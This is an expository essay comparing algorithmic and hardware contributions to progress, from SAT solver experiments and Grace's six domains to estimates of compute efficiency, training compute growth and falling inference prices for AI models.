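Fichte and colleagues tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They gave each solver the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes per problem, on both a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III and a 2019 computer with a 3 GHz Xeon. The table shows how many problems each solver solved.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer | Gain from new hardware |
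|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 | 3 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 | 23 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 | 56 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 | 82 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 | 92 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 | 118 |
| *Average of the old solvers* | 53 | 80 | 27 |
| *Average of the new solvers* | 94 | 191 | 97 |

New solvers on the old computer solved slightly more problems on average than old solvers on the new one, 94 against 80. When Fichte and colleagues instead counted every problem that at least one solver in a group could solve, the two combinations tied at 124. They concluded that progress in algorithms had been at least as important as progress in hardware. The later article *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* concludes from the same challenge that algorithmic progress "dominates", but such close results hardly support this stronger claim.

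The table also shows that all three new solvers gained more problems from the new computer than any of the old ones did. Compared with old solvers on the old computer, new hardware alone added 27 problems and new solvers alone added 41, for a sum of 68, but the two together added 138. About half of the progress therefore required both.

Hardware's share of the credit then depends on the order of the changes. If the new computer comes first, it adds 27 of the 138 problems, or 20%. If the new solvers come first, it adds 97, or 70%. Taking logarithms, which removed this dependence for the car, only narrows the range here, to between 32% and 55%. One old solver, siege, gained as much from the new computer as the best of the new solvers did, each solving about 2.5 times as many problems as before. The other two old solvers gained far less than any new one.

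One reason is that programmers write solvers for the computers they have. The designers of Chaff, the solver family that includes zChaff, took the host computer's characteristics into account. Fichte and colleagues suspect that similar tuning explains why MapleSat19 was the best of the six on the new computer but the weakest new solver on the old one.

The solving method also matters. Older solvers use DPLL, a procedure that tries values for the variables one at a time and backs up whenever it reaches a contradiction. It may reach the same contradiction many times in different branches of the search. Newer solvers use CDCL, which finds the cause of each contradiction and adds a rule that prevents it from recurring. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers of both types in a uniform style, without hardware-specific tricks. In the test, his basic DPLL solver handled 6 problems on the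 old computer and 4 on the new one, while his CDCL solver handled 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one.

A likely reason is that a better algorithm makes a faster computer more useful. If every extra variable doubles the number of steps a solver needs, a computer that is 16 times faster can handle only four more variables in the same time. If a better method needs just 10% more steps for each extra variable, the same computer can handle 29 more.

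The test limited every solver to one processor core and at most 512 megabytes of memory per problem, so the 2019 computer could not use most of its advantages, and the measured hardware gain is probably too low. The number of solved problems is also a rough measure, because it depends on how many problems in the set happen to be slightly too hard for a solver. And nobody checked the answers in this version of the experiment. Fichte and colleagues later dropped Grasp and zChaff because of bugs and wrong answers, and repeated the test with two other old solvers. The pattern held, with new hardware adding 33 to 62 problems for the old solvers and 83 to 115 for the new ones.

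### Subtracting the gain from hardware

Most fields have no such experiment, often because nobody has kept the old programs working. But they do have records of results over many years and rough estimates of how fast computers improved. An analyst can estimate how much the faster computers contributed, subtract that from the total improvement, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Grace (2013) collected evidence of this kind in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The chess and Go rows below belong to one of her six fields.

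| Field | Progress | Part due to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solving | 5–15% a year in competitions | Small, as the computers hardly changed |
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year for four decades | About half |
| Go | About one stone a year for three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year for two decades | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
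| Mixed integer programming | Speed doubled every year | None, as tests used modern hardware |
| Machine learning | Ever smaller gains in percentage accuracy | No estimate |

A stone is a unit of handicap in Go, and mixed integer programming is a type of optimisation that businesses use for tasks such as production planning. Overall, Grace found that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms accounted for a third to a half of the combined gains. This range relies on the fields where she could compare the two, and she could not separate them in factoring or machine learning.

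Chess shows how sensitive the method is to the estimated benefit of faster hardware. A difference of 100 Elo rating points means the stronger player or program can expect to score about 64%. Chess programmers commonly estimate that doubling a processor's speed adds 60 points. If processors double in speed every two years, hardware supplies 30 of the 50 points that programs gain each year, leaving 20 for algorithms. But when one rating list changed its computers in 2008, the results suggested that a doubling added 30 points at most. Hardware would then supply no more than 15 points a year, leaving at least 35 for algorithms.

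An older estimate in Grace's report implies about 77 points for each doubling, which is higher than either. Its proponents supported it by attributing the whole improvement in chess programs between 1978 and 1989 to faster hardware. Grace considers that implausible, because it would mean that better software contributed nothing. To check her view, she compared two versions of the program Rybka on equivalent hardware, and the later one scored about 200 points more.

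Subtraction also credits algorithms with everything the analyst leaves out. The size of the largest number factored grew steadily for two decades, but the processor time spent on these records rose about ten-thousand-fold. Some of that increase came from faster processors, and the rest came from using more machines or running them for longer. An analyst who subtracts only the improvement in processor speed will mistake the extra machines and running time for better algorithms. Millidge's complaint that AI forecasts count better data as algorithmic progress concerns the same weakness.

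The dependence on order affects subtraction too. Suppose an analyst has only the first and last figures from the SAT experiment, 53 and 191, and wants to subtract the effect of hardware. If they measure that effect with old solvers, they will subtract 27 problems and credit algorithms with 80% of the progress. If they measure it with new solvers, they will subtract 97 and credit algorithms with 30%. An analyst who sees only one of these measurements can't tell from it that the other would differ.

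Grace mainly warns of selection bias, because people tend to write about algorithms that have improved quickly and some of her sources had a reason to emphasise success. Her figures on physics simulation come from a report that argued for funding such simulations. The report attributes a thousandfold speedup in modelling certain magnetic materials between 1970 and 1995 to computers, and a further ten-million-fold speedup to theory and algorithms. Algorithms would thus get 70% of the credit on a logarithmic scale, but this case is probably unusually favourable to algorithms.

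The bias can be large in SAT solving. João Marques-Silva, who helped develop Grasp, collected solving times for problems that illustrated the field's progress. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, an average speedup of more than fivefold a year, though it is unclear which computers he used. In competitions, where the organisers chose the problems in advance, Grace found improvements of 5 to 15% a year. She therefore recommends giving more weight to competitions than to retrospective studies. But competitions also tend to reward qualities that are easy to measure, such as speed, and these may improve faster than the qualities users care about.

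### Gains that grow with the size of the problem

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced the selection problem by starting from 57 textbooks. They listed every problem that the textbook writers considered important enough to discuss, and traced the algorithms for each in more than 1,100 research papers. This gave them 113 "families" of algorithms, each for a single problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network.

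They compared algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. A simple way to sort a list takes about n² steps, and a good one about n × log₂ n. The good method is about 100 times faster for a thousand items, 50,000 times faster for a million, and 33 million times faster for a billion. So how much sorting algorithms have improved depends on the length of the list, whereas a faster processor speeds up sorting by roughly the same factor at any length.

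The same dependence appears across the whole collection. Sherry and Thompson calculated each family's average yearly improvement at three problem sizes and compared it with the improvement in computer hardware between 1978 and 2017.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
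| One billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only once the problem size reached about one trillion. Averages are not very informative, since nearly half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In most of that 14%, the work had grown exponentially, multiplying with each extra item, and new algorithms made it grow much more slowly. No improvement in hardware could have had the same effect. This variation also helps explain why Grace's sources disagree so much, since a few well-chosen examples can support almost any conclusion.

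Sherry and Thompson calculated these gains from formulas and did not time any programs. The formulas omit constant factors, so an algorithm that needs n steps and one that needs a billion times n steps count as equally good. They were able to reconstruct the full number of steps for the first and latest algorithms in 65% of the families, and the constants made almost no difference in those families. One exception is a method for multiplying large tables of numbers that Coppersmith and Winograd published in 1990. It needs fewer steps than earlier methods once the tables are large enough, but its constants are so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of it or its successors.

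A recent result on SAT is also theoretical. In *3-SAT*, a standard form of the problem, each condition in the formula involves at most three variables. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI disproved this with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (October 2026) published its own algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The title means that the number of steps is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables.

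For large enough problems, such an algorithm beats any method whose time grows exponentially, and its lead widens as problems get larger. The growth rate alone doesn't show how large the problems must be. For example, a hypothetical algorithm that takes 2 to the power of 100√n steps also scales better than one that takes 2ⁿ, but it is slower on every problem with fewer than 10,000 variables. The new result is an enormous algorithmic gain by Sherry and Thompson's measure, but only tests on real problems can show whether it makes any practical solver faster.

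Their measure can also miss progress that is useful in practice, because it counts only improvements in the worst case. Around 2000, according to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, CDCL solvers began to handle hardware-checking problems with tens of thousands of variables, up to a hundred times faster than any other approach. They exploited patterns in the problems engineers have, but still could not solve the hardest possible formulas.

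## How fast algorithms and compute have advanced AI

Sherry and Thompson could compare sorting methods by calculation because a method's design determines how many steps it takes. Researchers have no such calculation for how much compute a language model needs to reach a given level of skill, so they infer it from experiments or from records of existing models. Their estimates of algorithmic progress since 2012 range from less than twofold a year to well over tenfold, while estimates of the growth in compute agree much more closely.

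### From a better result to a saving in compute

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to rise for an old method to match a new one. The direct way to measure it is to train models with and without the new method. For Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers did this for several well-known improvements, using a version of GPT-2 scaled down to about 165 million parameters. They worked out how much more compute the model would have needed to reach the same *loss* without each improvement. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text.

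Such experiments cost too much for large models, so researchers often rely on a scaling law instead. Suppose that an old method follows this invented law, which ignores the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove:

loss = (compute ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP)^−0.1

With 10²⁰ FLOP the old method has a loss of 1. A new method with the same compute has a loss of 0.93. To find the gain, we set the old method's loss to 0.93 and solve for compute:

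compute-equivalent gain = (1 ÷ 0.93)^(1 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.1

A 7% fall in loss is therefore equivalent to about a doubling of compute. This estimate depends heavily on the exponent. If the exponent were 0.05 instead of 0.1, extra compute would help the old method less, and the same 7% fall would be equivalent to a 4.3-fold increase. A researcher who gets the exponent wrong will misjudge how much the algorithms improved, even after measuring both losses perfectly.

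### Image recognition, 2012 to 2022

Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI did not need the scaling law because they held performance fixed. They started from AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 did far better than its rivals at labelling photographs in the ImageNet collection. The correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs. They then retrained later designs, mostly from open-source code, and recorded how much compute each needed to match that accuracy. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less than AlexNet, ShuffleNet (2017) 21 times less, and EfficientNet (2019) 44 times less. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold saving each year.

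Hernandez and Brown found faster progress over shorter periods on other tasks. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 61 times less compute to match a translation system from three years earlier. A second version of OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, needed five times less compute to overtake the original from three months earlier. Hernandez and Brown warned that they had few data points and that the trends might not extend to other tasks. Their method also counts only the final training run, not the failed attempts before it, and leaves out the progress AlexNet itself made.

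Another weakness is that the estimate depends on the target chosen. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so algorithms appear to have contributed little, but it may need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms appear to have contributed nearly everything. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that this choice could change the estimated rate by a factor of about ten. The translation results may reflect this problem. The 61-fold reduction in compute comes to about fourfold a year, but at a higher standard of translation the Transformer achieved a ninefold reduction in a single year. That comparison also covers a later period, however, which could account for some of the difference.

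Erdil and Besiroglu therefore collected the published accuracy of more than a hundred ImageNet models, rather than using a single target, and fitted one formula to all of them. In the formula, accuracy depends on compute, the number of training images and the year. They treated the effect of the year, after accounting for compute and data, as algorithmic progress. They found that better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This is a 2.5-fold saving per year, with a range of 1.4-fold to eightfold that includes Hernandez and Brown's slower rate.

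The formula is curved, so each source's contribution to accuracy depends on which change comes first, as it did in the experiment with SAT solvers. Erdil and Besiroglu handled this with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that averages each contribution over every possible order. The SAT experiment has two orders. The new computer added 27 problems if it came first and 97 if it came second, so its Shapley value is the average, 62 of the 138 problems, or 45%. The new solvers added 41 or 111, for an average of 76, or 55%. Compute, data and algorithms can come in six orders, but the calculation is the same. Shapley values are convenient because they always add up to the whole gain, but how they divide it is a convention. In the SAT case, 70 problems required both the new computer and the new solvers, and the method credits half of them to each.

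In *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), a summary of their work, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute about 45% of progress in image recognition to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to more data. These are rough averages. Algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to the later ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, whose makers used much more compute and data.

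### Language models and the problem of hidden quality

Ho and colleagues extended this approach to language models in 2024. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and three standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law with two terms:

loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

Effective parameters are the actual parameters multiplied by a factor that grows by a constant percentage every year, and effective data is defined the same way. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the sum of the two factors' growth rates. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold reduction each year. The 95% interval ran from about 5 to 14 months, or from a fivefold to a 1.8-fold reduction a year. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation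 with updated data widened the range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

They also found that compute scaling had contributed more to lower losses than algorithms had, and that algorithms' share had fallen over time. According to MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, an article about the study, the researchers saw no slowdown in algorithmic progress and thought its share had fallen because compute was growing faster. They estimated that the Transformer was worth almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, which at the rate they found would reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to seven.

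The formula assumes that algorithm quality depends only on the year, so every developer in a given year has equally good algorithms. But developers differ in ways that the data doesn't record, and they decide how much to spend on training after seeing how well their methods work. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the result. Suppose that developers with better algorithms use less data because they can beat their rivals without it. Models trained on little data will then do surprisingly well, and a researcher who can't see the difference in algorithms will underestimate how much data matters. The estimated exponent will be too small, which makes algorithmic gains look large, as in the invented example.

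The estimates show a possible sign of this. Experiments with a fixed algorithm give a data exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. By that comparison, they would have overstated the growth rate ninefold. If the same correction also applied to parameters, a 2.7-fold saving each year would shrink to about 12%. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data.

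The bias could also make the estimate too low. If the firms with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, some of the gains from algorithms are attributed to data. Whitfill simulated data with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when the correlation between algorithmic quality and the amount of data was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. The direction of the bias in the real data is unknown, so the argument is a better reason to distrust the narrow interval of 5 to 14 months than to adopt a lower rate. Whitfill suggests experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random.

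### Estimates from many benchmarks at once

Loss on ordinary text has the advantage that researchers have measured it for many years, but it says little about how well a model writes programs or solves mathematical problems. Benchmarks test such abilities, but many are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one long scale. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models, and enough models had taken several benchmarks to link them all. Their formula gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty:

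score = S[slope × (capability − difficulty)]

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

To find the part due to algorithms, the researchers first needed to know how much compute alone raises capability. They looked at families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family differ in compute but share the same training recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. After they subtracted the effect of compute, the leading models had still improved by 0.297 units a year. The yearly saving in compute was therefore:

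e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result again depends on dividing by an uncertain number, and each family had only four models.

| Family used to measure the effect of compute | Capability per *e*-fold rise in compute | Yearly saving in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best estimated algorithms instead of the most capable models, the saving rose to about ninefold a year, with estimates from threefold to fortyfold. Their method partly answers Whitfill's objection, because algorithms don't vary within a model family. But it assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, and that compute raises capability by the same amount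 for old and new methods and for small and large models. They also left out distilled models, whose low training compute doesn't include the compute used for the teacher model.

Other methods give higher rates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached a given level of capability with less training compute than any before them. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute they needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This measures how quickly developers can reproduce an existing level of capability with less compute, and it includes *post-training*, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. Estimates of this kind often rest on a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute.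 If that were a monthly trend, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

Anson Ho, who co-led both of the papers on language models, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. These figures are his judgement and cover all training compute, including post-training. Ho considers the evidence poor, but several methods point to at least a several-fold reduction a year. In one simple comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, trained with the same amount of compute as GPT-3, did much better on a general-knowledge benchmark, which implies a two- to fivefold reduction a year.

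Ho also points out that a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to reconcile with the visible changes developers have made. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, should be nearly a million times more efficient, yet the two have fairly similar designs. He suspects that much of the difference comes from better data, and much of the rest from a few methods whose benefit grows with compute, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in their experiments. His tenfold rate therefore includes gains from both better data and better algorithms.

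### Training compute, spending and better chips

Researchers can measure compute more directly than algorithmic progress, because they can often estimate a model's training compute from its size and training data or from the chips its developer used. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth in leading language models' training compute at fivefold a year since 2020. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold, much narrower than any of the intervals for algorithms. For notable AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI found slightly slower growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

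A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, by training for longer or by using better chips. *Trends in AI* has no separate growth rate for training time, but it does have one for the cost of training, at 3.5-fold a year, and one for the computation that each dollar spent on chips buys, at 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these nearly reproduce the growth in compute:

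3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

The factor of 3.5 most likely already includes training time. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) calculated the hardware cost of a training run by multiplying the total hours its chips worked by an hourly cost per chip. By that method, a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs twice as much, so multiplying the 3.5 by a further factor for training time would count it twice.

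On a logarithmic scale, better value from chips accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and spending on more chips or longer use of them accounts for about three quarters. The figures don't cover exactly the same periods, and computation per dollar has grown in bursts. It hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Still, company accounts make the spending figures plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though these totals include the cost of running models for customers. An older estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, based on cloud rental prices, put growth in training costs at 2.6-fold a year (95% interval 2.1 to 3.2).

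Given the growth rate of compute, we can calculate the split between design and inputs for any assumed rate of algorithmic progress. In the table below, we assume that compute grows fivefold a year, with hardware contributing a factor of 1.49 and spending the rest. We use logarithms to calculate each source's share of the growth in effective compute. The rates in the first column are the ends of Ho's interval, his best guess, and the lower figure of about threefold that several studies support.

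| Assumed yearly algorithmic progress, including data | Algorithms and data | Hardware progress | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 30% | 17% | 53% |
| 3-fold | 41% | 15% | 45% |
| 10-fold | 59% | 10% | 31% |
| 50-fold | 71% | 7% | 22% |

Algorithms and data contribute more than compute scaling only if their rate is above fivefold a year, and the evidence is not enough to tell whether it is. Leading models gained 0.55 units a year on the benchmark scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, and 0.297 of those units remained after accounting for compute, which is almost an even split. Hardware progress contributes least at every rate in the table.

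The growth in spending may be hard to sustain. According to *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs' share of new chips would have to double every year.

### Why falling prices are a different measure

Estimates based on the price of using AI are much larger. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The study tracked the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna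 reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

This is a fall in the price of inference, and it has several causes besides better algorithms. We can write the price of an answer as a product:

price = operations per answer × hardware cost per operation × price charged relative to hardware cost

Only the first factor depends mainly on the model. Suppose, for example, that the number of operations falls threefold, computation per dollar rises 1.49-fold, and competition reduces the price relative to cost by a factor of 2.9. The price then falls 13-fold, although the model is only three times more efficient.

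Even the first factor mixes several things. A developer can make a small model cheap to run by distilling a larger one or by training the small model for much longer than usual. In both cases, users pay for fewer operations because someone used more compute beforehand, and the price of an answer may not reflect the cost of that compute.

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly achieved score first falls at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, but two years later at only 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. Companies may also sell below cost. One reader of their article asked how much of the fall comes from investors covering the companies' losses, which can't be determined from price data alone.

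Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove some of these effects. Using data from April 2024 to late 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. They then kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. From these, they estimated that the price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on science and mathematics tests. For a programming benchmark, they had only 19 models, too few to establish that the price fell at all.

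To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many firms can sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. They divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year that they interpret as algorithmic progress. The correction is incomplete, because developers can distil open-weight models too, and better data or better use of the chips would also lower their price. The threefold figure also leaves out much variation. Among models of all kinds, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

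The remaining threefold is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7-fold, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the two studies measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied the compute needed for training from 2012 to 2023, while the other study covers the compute needed to answer questions in 2024 and 2025. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes disputes the apparent consensus around three- to fourfold for similar reasons.

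Prices have fallen much less by some other measures. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds price indices from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, using benchmark scores to measure quality. Quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year in 2025 and 2026. When Zhu followed each model's own price over time, as statistical agencies do for software, the fall was only about 10%. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which offset the lower price per token. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, so they capture the savings available to a buyer who always switches to it, while Zhu's index reflects prices across the market. Zhu's results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models but changed the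 index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

The table sets out the main estimates. Ranges in brackets are the published intervals, converted to yearly rates where necessary.

| Source | What the number measures | Period | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI | Training compute needed to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold fall |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet | About 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold fall (1.4 to 8) |
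| Ho and colleagues | Training compute needed for a given loss on text | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold fall (1.8 to 5; with updated data, 1.5 to 64) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute needed for a given capability across benchmarks | Up to 2025 | 6-fold fall (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Least training compute that reaches an existing level of capability | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold fall |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | Judgement of the fall in all training compute for a given capability, from algorithms and data | Recent years, as of February 2026 | 10-fold fall (2 to 50) |
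| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given benchmark score | April 2024 to late 2025 | 5- to 10-fold fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same for open-weight models, after removing hardware prices | April 2024 to late 2025 | About 3-fold fall |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest price of a given benchmark score | Since 2023 | 13-fold fall |
| Zhu | Posted prices adjusted for quality | 2025–2026 | 2.1-fold fall |
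| Epoch AI | Training compute of leading language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold rise (4 to 6) |
| Epoch AI | Cost of training, including longer training | Trend as of November 2026 | 3.5-fold rise |
| Epoch AI | Computation per dollar spent on AI chips | Since 2023 | 1.49-fold rise |

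## Design gains that depend on how much of the input is used

Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. The equivalent assumption held for the car, but in AI a method may save little in a small run and a lot in a large one. Such a *scale-dependent gain* comes from design and input together, and gains of this kind may account for most of the measured algorithmic progress in language models.

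### What small experiments can explain

The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues. An estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions that could account for this. They measured compute-equivalent gains through *ablations*, experiments that replace one part of a modern model with an older equivalent.

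The test model was a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The largest single improvement, 87%, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters made training 1.67 times as efficient, and a newer way of encoding word order made it 1.44 times as efficient. Most other changes mattered less.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they imply that the modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this is like putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part contributed.

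Some inventions are hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took estimates from other studies. They credited a factor of 2 to *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, up to 3 to better data, and about 1.6 to better ways of splitting text into tokens. These bring the total to about 76, still 290 times too small.

### LSTMs and Transformers

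A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads text one token at a time. It updates a fixed-size memory at each step, so anything it needs later must fit in that memory. A Transformer uses attention to look back at earlier tokens directly. In training, where the whole text is available, it can also process every token at once. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that this suits parallel hardware, although the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

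Parallel processing saves time but not FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues counted FLOP, so the advantage they measured is in addition to the time saved by parallel processing. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each type. Before fitting, they subtracted 1.9 from every loss, which is their estimate of the loss that no amount of compute can remove.

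LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 × compute^−0.067

Transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 × compute^−0.093

The Transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute grows. To keep up, the LSTM's compute must grow in proportion to the Transformer's compute raised to the power of 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or about 1.39. A tenfold increase for the Transformer then requires a 24-fold increase for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, grows by a factor of 2.4. The researchers found a 7.9-fold advantage at one level of loss and a 29-fold advantage at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

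They found no comparable effect for the smaller improvements. Undoing four of the main changes made to Transformers since 2017 changed the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. These changes give roughly the same modest saving at every size tested.

### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

A second scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistaken rule for splitting a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any extra compute into parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow about equally, and this became known as the Chinchilla rule, after their model. Later work traced the earlier error partly to the small size of the OpenAI experiments and to parameters the team had left out of its count.

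The formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use show how far apart the two rules are for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 1.2 trillion | 140 billion |
| Chinchilla | 41 billion | 4 trillion |

At this size, a developer who follows the Chinchilla rule can match the loss of a model built by Kaplan's rule with about 18 times less compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP the reduction is only a factor of 1.2, because the two rules lead to models that perform almost equally well. Both calculations treat the Chinchilla formula as exact. They also measure a gain that developers actually made only if those developers had been following Kaplan's rule, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they had.

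### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| *Total* | about 3,360 | 100% |

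Two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88% of the total. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large as that total. Better data and other inventions that the study left out may explain the difference, or the extrapolation may be wrong.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions together give only about a 20-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with the 32-fold gain chips would make in ten years if their performance doubled every two years. So hardware may have improved more than algorithms for small models, while algorithms improved far more for large ones.

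The two totals also show how much of the gain needed more compute. The ratio of 3,360 to 20 is about 170, which is 63% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. This part required both the new methods and larger training runs. A freeze on compute would have prevented it, so by that test it counts as input-driven, even though people had to invent the Transformer first.

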